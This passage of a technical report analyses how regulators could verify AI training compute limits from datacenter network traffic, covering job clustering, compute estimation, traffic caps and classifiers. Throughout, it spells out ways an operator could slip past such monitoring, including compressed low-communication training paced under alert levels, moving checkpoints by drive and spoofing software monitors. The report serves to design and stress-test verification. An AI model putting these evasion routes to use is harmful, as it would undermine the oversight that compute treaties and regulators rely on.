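Foerster, Marette and colleagues, in *Analyzing the Communication Clusters in Datacenters*, used biclustering, which lets a machine belong to several groups. They divided traffic from three Facebook clusters into time windows, kept only the pairs that exchanged the most data in each window, and searched for groups of senders that communicated heavily with groups of receivers. Small groups often produced much of the traffic, and the groups were fairly stable over time.

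Overlapping clusters would help with shared storage, since a storage server could belong to many jobs without merging those jobs into one. But the Facebook machines ran web servers, databases and batch processing, not AI training. The method also looks for groups in which most senders communicate with most receivers. In a 16-member gradient ring, only 16 of the 256 possible sender–receiver pairs carry traffic, about 6%, so a search for dense groups could easily miss it. Connected components suit rings better if the verifier first removes links that do not belong to any job.

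### Shared machines that fuse jobs

Storage servers and schedulers are the most obvious source of misleading links. Suppose a storage server in the toy cluster sends training data to A1 and C1. The first step now puts A1, B1, C1 and D1 in one group with the storage server, while A2 and B2 form a second group and C2 and D2 a third. No two of these groups have the same server list, so the second step merges nothing, and the program reports three groups, none of which is a job. If every accelerator reads from the storage server, the program reports one job that covers the whole cluster.

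This failure is recognisable in the communication graph because one machine links to many others, and the cluster splits into separate groups when the verifier removes that machine. A scheduler produces the same star shape with very little traffic, because it sends only short commands and status checks. Storage links can carry much more traffic. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes restarts in which a job transfers terabytes from a remote file system, so two jobs that restart in the same window could appear strongly connected.

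The simplest remedy is to measure a network that storage does not use. *FlowPulse* (Krebs, Gavrilenko and colleagues, 2025) describes backend networks dedicated to communication between GPUs, and Meta's design also keeps checkpoints off the backend. LLMPrism starts from a list of accelerators and the flows on the network that connects them, so storage servers presumably do not enter its analysis. If storage shares the network, the verifier can exclude known storage addresses. It would have to confirm that those machines are storage, because the prover could otherwise hide accelerators by listing them as storage.

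Weighting links by volume also helps, but it works poorly in short windows. In the 16-replica example, a checkpoint is about a fifth the size of the gradient traffic in one ten-second step. Over an hour with one checkpoint, storage traffic is about 0.05% of gradient traffic, so a rule that drops links carrying less than 1% of an accelerator's traffic would remove the storage link. In the minute that contains the checkpoint, storage traffic is 3.3% of gradient traffic, so the same rule would keep the link.

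Raising the threshold to 10% would also remove pipeline traffic, which was only about 6% of data-parallel traffic in the Llama 3 70B figures from Zabreyko and colleagues. In the 16-replica example, dropping the pipeline links would leave each pipeline stage as a separate cluster and make the run look like 16 jobs of 128 accelerators each. Lengthening the window to an hour separates storage traffic from pipeline traffic much better than raising the threshold does.

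### Links between inference replicas

A load balancer, which assigns users' requests to replicas, has a link to every replica of a service. If it appears in the communication graph, it joins hundreds of independent replicas into one cluster that could look like a very large job. Its links again form a star and carry little traffic. The verifier can remove the load balancer or ignore north–south traffic when it searches for jobs. This problem is not specific to AI. In Prism's data, the few destinations shared by machines with different functions were usually common services such as gateways and authentication.

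Machines used for disaggregated serving are harder to separate into groups because KV transfers run directly between accelerators and keep changing destination. In a busy service, these transfers could link every prefill machine to every decoding unit within a minute, and they may be too large for a volume threshold to remove.

Counting the windows in which each pair communicates might work better, since any given prefill machine and decoding unit may communicate only occasionally. If the verifier keeps only the persistent pairs, a disaggregated service should divide into units that each hold a copy of the model. This method would work less well for a very busy service, in which every pair communicates in every window. The verifier might then have to accept the whole service as one cluster and rely on its type of internal traffic to show that it is not training.

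### Missing flows that split a job

Missing records can instead split one job into several groups. A ring stays connected if one link is missing, but two missing links cut it into separate arcs. LLMPrism's second step is also affected. In the toy cluster, if the record between C2 and D2 is missing, C2 has the server list C and D2 has the server list D. Neither matches the list C, D of the rest of job 2, so the job splits into three groups.

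How much this matters depends on the sampling rate. Suppose the switches record 1% of flows at random, and a pair of accelerators exchanges 20 flows in each ten-second step. In one minute the pair exchanges 120 flows, and the chance that the switches record none of them is:

0.99¹²⁰ ≈ 30%

A 16-member ring would almost certainly appear broken with almost a third of its links missing. Over ten minutes, a linked pair exchanges 1,200 flows, and the chance of missing them all falls to about 1 in 170,000. A longer window therefore corrects random losses very well, but it doesn't help when a switch never reports, because the same links are missing every time.

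Broken rings can usually be detected. Every member of a complete ring has one partner that sends to it and one that receives from it, while the accelerators next to a break have only one of these. Cluster size can be another clue. *SkeletonHunter* found that customers of Alibaba Cloud's service chose from a limited set of job sizes, such as 128, 512 and 1,024 accelerators, and that most sizes were multiples of eight, so a cluster of 37 accelerators is probably missing some members.

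The verifier can also relax the second step by merging groups whose Jaccard similarity exceeds a threshold such as 90%. If one of the eight groups in the 16-replica example loses two of its 256 accelerators, its similarity with the other groups falls from 100% to 99.2%, so the verifier would still merge them. The verifier would also sometimes merge separate jobs that share nearly all their servers, but such jobs should be rare where customers rent whole servers.

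### Groups that rarely synchronise

Low-communication training makes one job look like several, even when the flow records are complete. In the earlier DiLoCo example, 16 groups of 128 accelerators synchronise once every 83 minutes, so a randomly chosen one-minute window has about a 1% chance of including a synchronisation. In any other window, LLMPrism would report 16 separate jobs, correctly grouping the machines that exchanged data during that minute.

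A window longer than 83 minutes would catch the synchronisation but could merge unrelated jobs that ran on the same machines at different times. On Alibaba Cloud, more than half of containers lasted less than an hour, and 70% lasted less than 100 minutes. If one job ran on servers A and B and a later one on B and C, the long window would connect all three servers.

The verifier may do better to find the jobs minute by minute and then follow each one through time. It can match clusters in successive windows by their members, allowing for a few changes. For instance, replacing one of 256 nodes leaves 255 in common out of 257 across the two windows, a similarity of 99.2%. It can then search for links between the clusters that have kept nearly the same members for many hours. This excludes most short jobs, and a link that recurs every 83 minutes between the same clusters is unlikely to be a stray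 flow.

If the operator spreads the synchronisation evenly, at the 8 megabits per second calculated earlier, each accelerator sends about 60 megabytes to other groups every minute. LLMPrism's first step would immediately join the groups, because it counts any flow as a link. The 1% volume threshold that removes storage links would also remove these links wherever an accelerator sends more than 0.8 gigabits per second in total. A verifier should therefore keep light but persistent links in a second graph instead of discarding them when it draws the job boundaries.

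The groups could also synchronise through shared storage, without any direct links between them. Each group would write its changes to a storage server and read the others' changes from there. A verifier that removed storage servers from the graph to avoid merging separate jobs would then lose the only evidence that the groups belong together. It would have to record how much each cluster writes and reads, and check whether several clusters repeatedly do so at about the same time.

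Similar behaviour is a weaker clue. Sixteen clusters with the same size, parallelism and step length might be parts of one run, but customers often choose standard sizes and popular models, so unrelated jobs can match. The verifier could use such matches to decide which clusters to watch for rare links.

None of the tests by Jiang and colleagues covered low-communication training. DLNetBench, a benchmark program described in *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026), could help fill this gap. It imitates the communication of training jobs and lets researchers control where each job runs, how it communicates and which other jobs run at the same time, so they would know which machines belong to each job. If they added inference services, shared storage and jobs that rarely synchronise, they could measure how often a grouping method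 merges separate jobs or splits a single one under the conditions that LLMPrism's tests left out.

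## Estimating a job's size and separating it from small permitted jobs

Recognising a training job and finding its machines isn't enough to tell whether the job is permitted, because small and large runs can have the same traffic pattern. They differ in how many accelerators they use, how long they run and how many operations they perform in total, and a compute threshold limits only the total operations.

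A model's size is a poor guide to accumulated compute. Gradient traffic shows roughly how many parameters a model has, but not how long the operator will train it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) include training compute estimates for eight small models. One with a billion parameters took 6.5 × 10^23 operations, nearly nine times as many as another with 3.8 billion.

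### From accelerator-hours to operations

The guidelines give a formula for estimating compute from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of accelerators, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of each accelerator in operations per second, and U the utilisation, meaning the average share of that peak the job achieves. Suppose the peak is 10^15 operations per second, about that of an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, and the utilisation is 40%. To reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations, a job then needs:

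10^24 ÷ (0.4 × 10^15) = 2.5 × 10^9 accelerator-seconds ≈ 694,000 accelerator-hours

That is 1,000 accelerators for 29 days, or 10,000 for about three days.

Network telemetry gives the duration and, once the verifier has grouped machines into jobs, the number of accelerators. The peak speed depends on the chip type, which the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would require states to list in a register and update every 90 days. Utilisation is harder, because flow records don't show how efficiently a chip computes between exchanges. If the verifier knows only that it lies between 20% and 50%, the estimates for 1,000 accelerators are:

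| Utilisation | Operations after 29 days | Time to reach 10^24 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.0 × 10^23 | 58 days |
| 40% | 1.0 × 10^24 | 29 days |
| 50% | 1.25 × 10^24 | 23 days |

Between day 23 and day 58, the verifier can't tell whether the job has crossed the limit. By comparison, the European Commission (2025) expects estimates from developers, who know their programs, to be accurate within 30%.

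Numerical precision widens the range because an H100 performs about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, and the draft treaty counts each 8-bit operation in full. At 50% utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic, 1,000 accelerators would reach the limit in under 12 days. A verifier who knows neither the precision nor the utilisation therefore faces a fivefold range.

A job's estimated size also depends on which operations are counted. A program that recomputes its whole forward pass to save memory does about a third more arithmetic. The Commission leaves this recomputation out of its total, but a measurement of chip activity would include it.

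A second method does not need a utilisation figure because it uses the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. A verifier could estimate the parameter count from the gradient traffic and the tokens per step from the pipeline traffic, if it knew the number format and how many numbers represent each token. The method works badly for mixture-of-experts models. DeepSeek-V3 uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, so an estimate based on its full gradient would be 18 times too high.

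Heim and colleagues point out that a customer's total compute is an upper bound on any single workload, which can sometimes be enough to rule out a violation without classifying the workloads. For example, 100 of these accelerators running at their full 16-bit peak would need 116 days to reach the treaty limit of 10^24 operations, so a customer who rents them for a month could not violate it with them. But a total above the limit does not show that any single job exceeded it. A university cluster with 1,000 accelerators at 40% utilisation performs about 1.3 × 10^25 operations a year, 13 times the limit, even if every job on it is small and permitted.

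### Thresholds in proposals and laws

The compute limit a verifier must check varies by a factor of 10,000 across current proposals and laws. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that four set no compute threshold. Scher and colleagues set three thresholds. The European Commission's *Article 51* page gives the EU's figure in the consolidated text of the AI Act, as of July 2026. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 used the same figure.

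| Operations | Rule | What happens above it | Time on 1,000 accelerators at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Draft treaty | Training needs approval and monitoring | 7 hours |
| 10^23 | Draft treaty, for further training of existing models | Prohibition | 2.9 days |
| 10^24 | Draft treaty, for any training run | Prohibition | 29 days |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | Presumption of "high impact capabilities", with extra duties | 9.5 months |
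| 10^26 | California's act | Transparency duties for the developer | 7.9 years |

The rescinded US Executive Order 14110 also set its reporting threshold for training runs at 10^26 operations. None of these laws forbids training above its threshold, so an error in the estimate has milder consequences than under the treaty. Ansari adds that the EU and US rules rely on compute figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check.

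A verifier who relies on traffic may also be unable to tell which of the treaty's two prohibitions applies to a run. A run of 5 × 10^23 operations is allowed, with approval, if it trains a new model, but prohibited if it continues training an old one, and the traffic during the run could be identical in both cases. The start may differ, because a new model begins with random weights while further training has to load existing ones. But a new model's run also loads saved weights whenever it restarts, so the verifier would need to have seen the run's first start.

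### Linking a job's parts over time

A long run rarely stays on the same machines without interruption. The operator may stop it after a fault, resume it with fewer accelerators or move it to make room for something else. The Commission's method for such runs is to apply the formula separately to each period with a constant number of accelerators and add up the results. With the same accelerators at 40% utilisation, a run in three parts might look like this:

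| Part | Accelerators | Days | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 | 12 | 4.1 × 10^23 |
| Second | 500 | 10 | 1.7 × 10^23 |
| Third | 2,000 | 7 | 4.8 × 10^23 |
| Total | | | 1.07 × 10^24 |

Each of the three parts is below half the treaty limit, but their total exceeds the limit. The verifier therefore has to establish that they belong to one run.

If a job restarts on mostly the same machines, the verifier can match its members before and after the gap. If it moves to different machines, the checkpoint is probably the best way to link the two runs, because the new job must load what the old one saved. For the 671-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, the verifier would look for a read of about eight terabytes from the storage location where the previous job last wrote that amount.

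The gradient size should also carry over. Changing the number of replicas changes the total gradient traffic and may change the step length, but dividing the total traffic by 2(N − 1), where N is the new number of replicas, gives the same gradient size as before. A matching gradient size is weak evidence on its own, though, because two companies fine-tuning the same public model would also match. Adding their jobs together could make two permitted runs look like a violation, so the verifier should also look for a shared checkpoint or a common customer.

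A prover could break the link by copying the checkpoint to another site before resuming. Sending an eight-terabyte checkpoint over a 10-gigabit connection takes about 1.8 hours and should stand out in a training cluster's outside traffic, but carrying it out on drives would leave no trace there. Scher and colleagues would require 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips and would forbid rotating small unmonitored groups of chips among sites to defeat monitoring. These rules would not catch a run that moves between data centers, because the checkpoint can move without the chips.

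A run can also pause for months, so the verifier needs to keep each job's estimated compute, gradient size and checkpoint records long after the traffic stops. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim in which cloud providers would track each customer's accumulated chip-hours and set warnings at fixed fractions of the threshold. If the verifier assumes 50% utilisation to be cautious, the 10^24 limit corresponds to about 556,000 accelerator-hours, and a warning at half the limit would come at 278,000.

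### Work divided among providers

A developer could also split a run across several cloud companies, each of which would see only part of it. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, argue that this is probably detectable. They call splitting or disguising work to avoid regulation "compute structuring", by analogy with breaking up bank transactions to avoid reports. A developer might run the parts in sequence, each starting from the previous part's weights, or run them simultaneously as replicas that exchange updates. It might also disguise training as another workload, for instance by adding fake internet traffic to make it resemble inference.

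Seferis and Fist's method starts with a simple classifier at each provider. It compares a job's total operations, operations per second and bandwidth between nodes with three thresholds. A job counts as "training" if it exceeds all three or the customer declares it as training, "potentially training" if it exceeds one or two, and "non-training" otherwise. For a legal limit of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest a threshold of 10^24 operations for a single job, so that the classifier can still flag the pieces of a larger run.

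A second procedure adds up each customer's flagged jobs. It combines jobs that follow one another, and jobs that run simultaneously if they exchange more than a set amount of data. If the combined total or rate is too high, an inspection follows. The rate can reveal a large run long before the total reaches the limit.

The argument depends on five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten providers can host frontier training.
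- Providers can record the necessary measurements without reading customers' data.
- They can verify who their customers are.
- They can report large jobs to one another or to a central body.
- Developers want to finish training within about 18 months, so making a hidden run take three years or more is good enough.

The fourth assumption is the furthest from current practice. Ansari notes that records stay with individual providers and do not cover computers that companies own. The third is also hard to meet because the method adds up jobs by customer, so a developer using several front companies would have several totals unless the identity checks linked them.

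Seferis and Fist argue that a crude classifier is enough because disguising a training job can add activity but cannot remove the compute, speed or bandwidth that training requires. This argument is convincing for compute but less so for bandwidth, since low-communication training and LoRA reduce traffic by changing the training method itself. A large job of either kind would still exceed the compute threshold and count as "potentially training", but so would a large inference service or climate simulation. The classifier avoids missing large training runs mainly by flagging most large jobs of any kind. Seferis and Fist accept the extra inspections because they expect few companies to be involved and false alarms to impose fairly little burden.

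That trade-off gets much worse at the treaty's lower limit of 10^24 operations. Spreading 10^26 operations over three years takes about 10^18 operations per second, or roughly 2,600 accelerators at 40% utilisation, which few customers have. Spreading 10^24 operations over the same period takes only 26 accelerators, so a rate threshold would flag almost every job that uses more than three eight-accelerator nodes. The verifier would then have to rely on traffic patterns to separate training from everything else, a difficult classification that the method was meant to avoid.

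Seferis and Fist reason through possible evasions but do not test their method on real or simulated jobs. They acknowledge that public workload datasets do not represent frontier training. Ansari reports that classification becomes less accurate when training is distributed across providers, which is the case the method has to handle.

Seferis and Fist identify one clear way to defeat the method, which is to split training into parallel parts that exchange almost no data. A developer might train the experts of a mixture-of-experts model separately and combine them at the end. They doubted that decentralised training would scale, because the experiments they cite used models of up to a billion parameters on four servers. INTELLECT-1 has already exceeded that size, with ten billion parameters. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) predicts from simulations that distributed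 runs could exceed the treaty's compute limit even under its hardware restrictions.

### Many permitted experiments

Before a large training run, AI developers normally run many small experiments to compare model designs, data and settings. Suppose a company runs 200 experiments of 9 × 10^21 operations each. Each is below the draft treaty's approval threshold, but together they use 1.8 × 10^24 operations, almost twice the limit for a single run. Whether this is a violation depends on how the treaty defines a single run.

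The draft treaty's definition of a training run includes "large-scale hyperparameter searches that update parameters", meaning systematic trials of different training settings. The 200 experiments could therefore count as one prohibited run if they form such a search, but are probably 200 permitted runs if they test unrelated ideas. The Commission instead excludes experiments that improve a model only through what researchers learn from them, but counts the compute used to produce any weights that the developer merges into the final model. It also counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible, even if the developer later discards the data. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting all of a project's compute and suggests regulating developers or families of similar models instead of individual models.

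Traffic could help enforce the Commission's rule, because a developer who merges models has to bring their weights together. The verifier would see one job read checkpoints that many earlier jobs had written, and could then add up the compute of those jobs. But until the merge, 200 separately trained experts would look the same as 200 unrelated experiments. The developer could also merge them on an unmonitored computer, since averaging weights takes very little arithmetic. Counting by project would not depend on seeing the merge, but the verifier would need customer records or declarations, because flow records cannot show which experiments belong to the same project. A university whose many research groups share one account could also exceed a project limit without training a large model.

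## Setting a traffic limit between training and inference

A verifier can make mistakes when grouping machines into jobs, estimating the jobs' size or comparing their traffic patterns. It could skip most of this work by setting a single limit on traffic between groups of machines and treating anything above it as a sign of training. The limit can be a rate, such as one megabyte per second, or a volume, such as two gigabytes per hour. Exceeding it can trigger an alert, or network equipment can enforce it as a hard cap.

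*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes two versions of a traffic limit. One arranges AI chips in fixed pods, with fast links inside each pod and severely limited communication outside it. The other sets an adjustable maximum on the number of connected chips or the total bandwidth between them. Either version should slow training much more than inference, because inference needs no gradient exchange between replicas.

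### Calculating a limit

Scher and Thiergart worked out a possible cap from published figures for Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained mostly with 128 H100s per replica. They treat each group of 128 as a pod. A 16-bit gradient for 405 billion parameters takes up about 810 gigabytes, and each pod must send one and receive one every 6.2 seconds, or 131 GB/s in each direction. For inference, they scaled up a reported speed of 5,000 input tokens per second on 16 accelerators and allowed 17 bits per token:

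5,000 × 128/16 × 17/8 = 85,000 bytes per second

Training therefore needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as inference. Scher and Thiergart then assumed that someone evading the limit could synchronise 100 times less often and compress each exchange by a factor of 100, which would reduce the training traffic to 13.1 MB/s. A cap of 125 KB/s (one megabit per second) would still slow such a run by a factor of about 100 while leaving enough bandwidth for inference.

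An evader could also use pipeline parallelism between pods, which would then exchange activations instead of gradients. If each token's activations are 5,000 two-byte numbers, the cap allows 12.5 tokens per second. Even with 100-fold compression, training would be about 2,000 times slower than Llama's.

The inference estimate is already out of date. At the input speed DeepSeek reported for its prefill machines in 2025, a pod of 128 accelerators would receive about 1.2 million tokens per second. At the same 17 bits per token, that is 2.5 MB/s, or 20 times the cap. Scher and Thiergart meant their numbers only as an illustration and expected limits to need revising. But raising the cap to keep up with faster inference also gives an evader more bandwidth.

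### The two-node experiment

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), supervised by Scher, tested the idea on real hardware in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*. They rented two nodes with two A100 accelerators each, connected by a single 100-gigabit Ethernet link. A small program on each node read the network counters every 15 seconds and sent the readings to a database. Most of the published results are five-minute averages of about 20 readings.

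For the forbidden workload, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and a mixture-of-experts model with 3.7 billion parameters, fully sharding both across the two nodes. For permitted work, they ran a 70-billion-parameter language model, an image generator and a video generator. They also trained the Llama model with DiLoCo, with each node working independently for 500 steps between synchronisations.

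| Workload | Traffic between the nodes |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | About 1 to 3 GB/s |
| Text inference | About 10 kB/s, with brief spikes |
| Image generation, one request every two seconds | Peaks near 700 kB/s |
| Video generation | Bursts further apart, and less traffic than for images |
| DiLoCo training | None for long periods, then spikes of 150 to 200 MB/s |

From these results, Sarbakysh and Moskvin chose two alert levels, 1 MB/s and 2 GB per hour. The hourly level is stricter for steady traffic, since it allows an average of only 0.56 MB/s. An image service running continuously at 700 kB/s would send 2.5 GB per hour and set off the hourly alert. Doubling its request rate would probably set off the 1 MB/s alert too.

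They also conclude that 1 MB/s would work as a hard cap. The ring formula supports this. With 16-bit numbers, fully sharded training of the 8-billion-parameter model on four accelerators sends about 36 GB out of each node per step. At 1 MB/s, one step would take ten hours, and the 400 steps of their training test would take more than five months.

### The DiLoCo result

DiLoCo reduced the total traffic between the nodes from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but it still triggered the alerts. Each synchronisation produced traffic more than a hundred times the 1 MB/s level. A two-gigabyte synchronisation takes less than a fifth of a second at the link's full speed, but even if the 15-second readings had missed the peak, the hourly level would have triggered an alert.

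This shows a simple limit can detect basic DiLoCo when nobody tries to hide it. The nodes sent their updates in bursts, whereas later variants compress the updates and spread them out. With two nodes and 16-bit numbers, each node sends about 16 gigabytes per synchronisation, eight times the hourly allowance. At four bits per number, it sends four gigabytes, which it could spread over two hours without exceeding either level. If each training step took 15 seconds, 500 steps would last just over two hours, so the run could continue at full speed without triggering an alert. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test such a variant, and they list further advances in distributed training among the main threats to the method.

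### What the gap in traffic measures

The 100,000-fold gap between training and text inference may not hold for large services. Sarbakysh and Moskvin ran the 70-billion-parameter model on a single node, so the link carried little besides requests and answers. Large services spread one replica over many nodes. By the earlier estimate for DeepSeek's chatbot, a decoding node sends about 150 gigabytes per second in expert exchanges, which is 150,000 times the 1 MB/s limit and far more than any training run in the experiment.

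The verifier can correct for this by measuring at the edge of a pod that holds a whole replica. nacicankaya notes that a measuring point captures traffic at its own level of the network and traffic going to higher levels, but can miss exchanges that stay below it. A monitor between racks, for example, misses expert exchanges within a rack. Nobody has measured how much training and inference traffic differ at the edge of a production pod. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a 72-accelerator unit serving DeepSeek-R1 needs 1.4 MB/s for its tokens alone, which exceeds their limit. The limit therefore has to grow with the size of the pod.

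Sarbakysh and Moskvin ran no scientific simulations either. In the earlier grid-model example, a node with eight accelerators would send about 2.5 GB/s to other nodes, which is within the range they measured for training. A traffic limit identifies jobs that communicate heavily between groups, whether or not they are training, so it would flag a climate model spread over several nodes as well as a language model in training.

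Loading a model also breaks the limit. At two bytes per parameter, the 70-billion-parameter model is 140 gigabytes and would take 39 hours to load at 1 MB/s. Under the stricter cap that Scher and Thiergart calculated, loading Llama 3.1 405B would take about 75 days. They suggest a physical switch that occasionally allows full speed, perhaps once every 48 hours. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest exempting rare bursts, or first sending the weights to a server the verifier trusts.

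An exemption for rare bursts could also let through a DiLoCo synchronisation. It would be safer to exempt only incoming data, which is enough for a serving pod to receive new weights. A training pod must also send updates, and these would still be subject to the limit. For the 671-billion-parameter model in the earlier examples, a four-bit update is about 336 gigabytes and would take a month to send at 125 KB/s.

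The prover controlled the monitor, which was ordinary software running on the machines it monitored. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call this version "trivially spoofable". It covered the main network card and the connections inside each node, but not management networks or other cards. Such a monitor may be enough for a company that wants to show good faith. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that some rules between states would need verification that withstands deliberate evasion, especially if cheating could bring a strategic advantage. Putting the limit in separate hardware would help, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that another group, Amodo, has built a prototype using network cards with their own processors. The verifier would also have to look for hidden links. Scher and Thiergart suggest enclosing each pod in a metal cage that blocks radio signals, because a covert connection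 about as fast as a 5G phone's could be enough for distributed training.

### Lucid Computing's design

Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, published in August 2026, proposes a complete data-center layout based on a traffic cap. The company hopes to build the system but has not yet done so. The main performance estimates come from an appendix that the company says an AI research tool generated, so they should count as calculations to check rather than test results.

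The design groups accelerators into pods of 72, just enough to serve the largest permitted model, which Lucid Computing assumes has six trillion parameters. A device at each pod's edge limits traffic to one gigabit per second (125 MB/s) in each direction, averaged over a minute. Pods can't contact one another directly. Every request goes through a router that picks a pod at random, so an evader can't reliably send data to a particular pod. Cameras, inspections and sealed enclosures protect the equipment.

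The design aims to stop the training of a model ten times larger than the biggest permitted one. At eight bytes per parameter, the weights and other working values for 60 trillion parameters take up 480 terabytes. A pod has 13.5 terabytes of fast memory, or 30.5 if the evader also uses slower memory, so one replica would need at least 16 pods. DiLoCo doesn't solve this problem, because it makes exchanges between replicas rarer but does nothing about exchanges within a replica. The evader would have to put different layers in different pods and pass activations through the cap. Lucid Computing estimates the slowdown as:

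slowdown = T × 2(S − 1) × b ÷ (f × β)

T is the number of tokens a pod could process per second without the cap, S is the number of pods the model is divided among, b is the bytes per token at each crossing, f is the share of pods that can use a given delivery, and β is the cap. With T = 12,000, S = 16, b = 8,192 after fourfold compression, f = 1/16 and β = 125 million bytes per second, the slowdown is about 377. Lucid Computing rounds this down to at least 350, so the run would need at least 350 times as many accelerators or take at least 350 times as long. Without compression, the slowdown is about 1,500.

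The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends heavily on the random router. If the operator could choose which pods sit behind each router, it could give all of them the same layers. Any pod could then use any delivery, so f would rise to 1 and the slowdown would fall to about 25. Lucid Computing acknowledges this and recommends that auditors control the assignment and reshuffle it regularly. The appendix also describes a case with stronger compression and an unusually narrow model, where the slowdown is about 140. Its final claim is only that the slowdown is at least 100.

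The estimate does not apply to models that fit inside a pod. At the training speed assumed in the appendix, one pod performs 2.88 × 10^17 operations per second, so it would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations in 40 days with almost no outside traffic. Lucid Computing says its design does not cover such runs and proposes rerunning samples of the work to check for them.

Lucid Computing adds that the cap and router would still prevent these smaller runs from spreading efficiently over many pods. This seems doubtful for low-communication training. Training the 671-billion-parameter model takes about 5.4 terabytes of memory at eight bytes per parameter, so each pod could hold a full replica. A four-bit update would leave the pod in about 45 minutes at 125 MB/s, well within the 83 minutes between synchronisations in the earlier DiLoCo example. The random router would not interfere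 much either, because every pod needs the same averaged update and can use whatever part of it arrives. If DiLoCo works at this scale and level of compression, the cap might hardly slow the run.

A traffic limit therefore needs a limit on the pod's memory or computing power as well. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) originally required owners to register any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, and it counted chips at different sites as one group if the bandwidth between them exceeded 25 gigabits per second. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that someone could evade this rule by training a model over slower links between many small, unregistered groups. The drafters responded by also requiring registration of any group with more than 1,280 gigabytes of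 accelerator memory. According to MIRI's simulations, this nearly doubles the cost of a secret frontier-scale run and requires five times as many sites.

### Why the limits differ a hundredfold

Lucid Computing's cap is 125 times the limit in the two-node experiment, but most of the difference comes from the size of the groups.

| Proposal | Accelerators per group | Limit per group | Limit per accelerator | Basis |
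|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | 128 | 125 KB/s | 1 KB/s | Text sent as compact token codes |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin | 2 | 1 MB/s | 500 KB/s | Small text, image and video tests |
| Lucid Computing | 72 | 125 MB/s | 1.7 MB/s | Prompts with many images, plus headroom |

Lucid Computing's pods have 36 times as many accelerators as the nodes in the experiment, so the limits per accelerator differ by a factor of only about 3.5. This remaining difference reflects different assumptions about permitted work. Lucid Computing estimates that a busy pod receives at most 5 to 6 MB/s of text, including the formatting around it, but 30 to 60 MB/s if many of the prompts contain images. It then at least doubles the higher figure so that ordinary users never reach the cap.

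Scher and Thiergart's calculation gives a cap per accelerator about 1,800 times lower than Lucid Computing's, because they assume slower chips and only tightly packed text. None of these numbers is a natural boundary between training and inference. An operator could reserve some pods for text and give them a much lower cap, as Scher and Thiergart suggest. Lowering Lucid Computing's cap from 125 MB/s to 12 MB/s would increase its estimated slowdown about tenfold, because the slowdown is inversely proportional to the cap.

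### Limits compared with trained classifiers

A traffic limit has practical advantages over a trained classifier. The verifier does not need recorded examples of every workload, and the prover knows in advance exactly what is allowed. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that deploying simple monitoring software would take a couple of person-weeks of engineering. The equipment only counts bytes, so the prover can encrypt everything that passes through it.

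Disguise is also less useful against a limit. An evader can fool a classifier by adding fake traffic or changing the timing of real traffic, but under a limit, fake traffic only uses up the allowance. To get past the limit, the evader has to train with less communication, which is a harder research problem. A hard limit also does not depend on the sampling interval, whereas a classifier that detects training steps needs fine-grained records. And when a limit slows a permitted job, the operator can complain and ask for an exception without anyone having accused it of a violation.

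These advantages are convincing for data centers that only serve models, but weaker for mixed facilities, where the limit would obstruct permitted work that a good classifier could recognise. Suppose a climate model runs on 512 accelerators, and each pod holds a block of four by four by four subdomains like those in the earlier example. Each pod would have to send about 10 GB/s to its neighbours, 80 times Lucid Computing's cap. Small permitted training runs have the same problem if they need more than one pod. An agreement could exempt these jobs, but the verifier would then need another way to confirm what they were.

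Even inference would have to change to comply with the cap. DeepSeek's decoding units had 144 accelerators, twice as many as Lucid Computing's pods. Its KV transfers took about 5 gigabits per second per accelerator by the earlier estimate, but the cap allows only 14 megabits per second, so prefill and decoding would have to run in the same pod. Some services could exceed the cap even without KV transfers. The illustrative embedding service described earlier sends 1.2 GB/s from 72 accelerators, nearly ten times the cap, though Lucid Computing expects only about 10 MB/s from this kind of work.

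Because the router assigns messages at random, a user's next message in a conversation will usually go to a different pod, which has to process the whole conversation again. Without its stored caches, DeepSeek would have had to process about 2.3 times as many input tokens. Lucid Computing allows for the extra traffic when it sets the cap and says that the effect on performance needs more research.

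Pods must also do nothing except answer inference requests, a requirement that Lucid Computing calls the most burdensome for developers. Any web searches or programs that a model requests would have to run outside the pod, with the results returning as new requests. Engineers could no longer debug a model interactively inside a pod, install software as needed or connect directly to a data store. Fine-tuning would also have to move elsewhere, even when the job fits in one pod and would stay well below the traffic limit.

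## Training a classifier and reading its error rates

A classifier may be better than a traffic limit in mixed data centers, where a limit would obstruct permitted work. The verifier has to train the classifier on examples of each kind of work, then measure how often it makes mistakes.

### From windows to a verdict

The verifier cuts each job's telemetry into windows, perhaps a minute long, and reduces each window to a list of numbers called features. The mean rate is one feature. Variability is another, usually expressed as the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. For periodicity, the verifier can use the shifted-copy comparison that reveals a job's step length, known as the autocorrelation. For a shift of k readings, it is:

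r(k) = Σ (xₜ − x̄)(xₜ₊ₖ − x̄) ÷ Σ (xₜ − x̄)²

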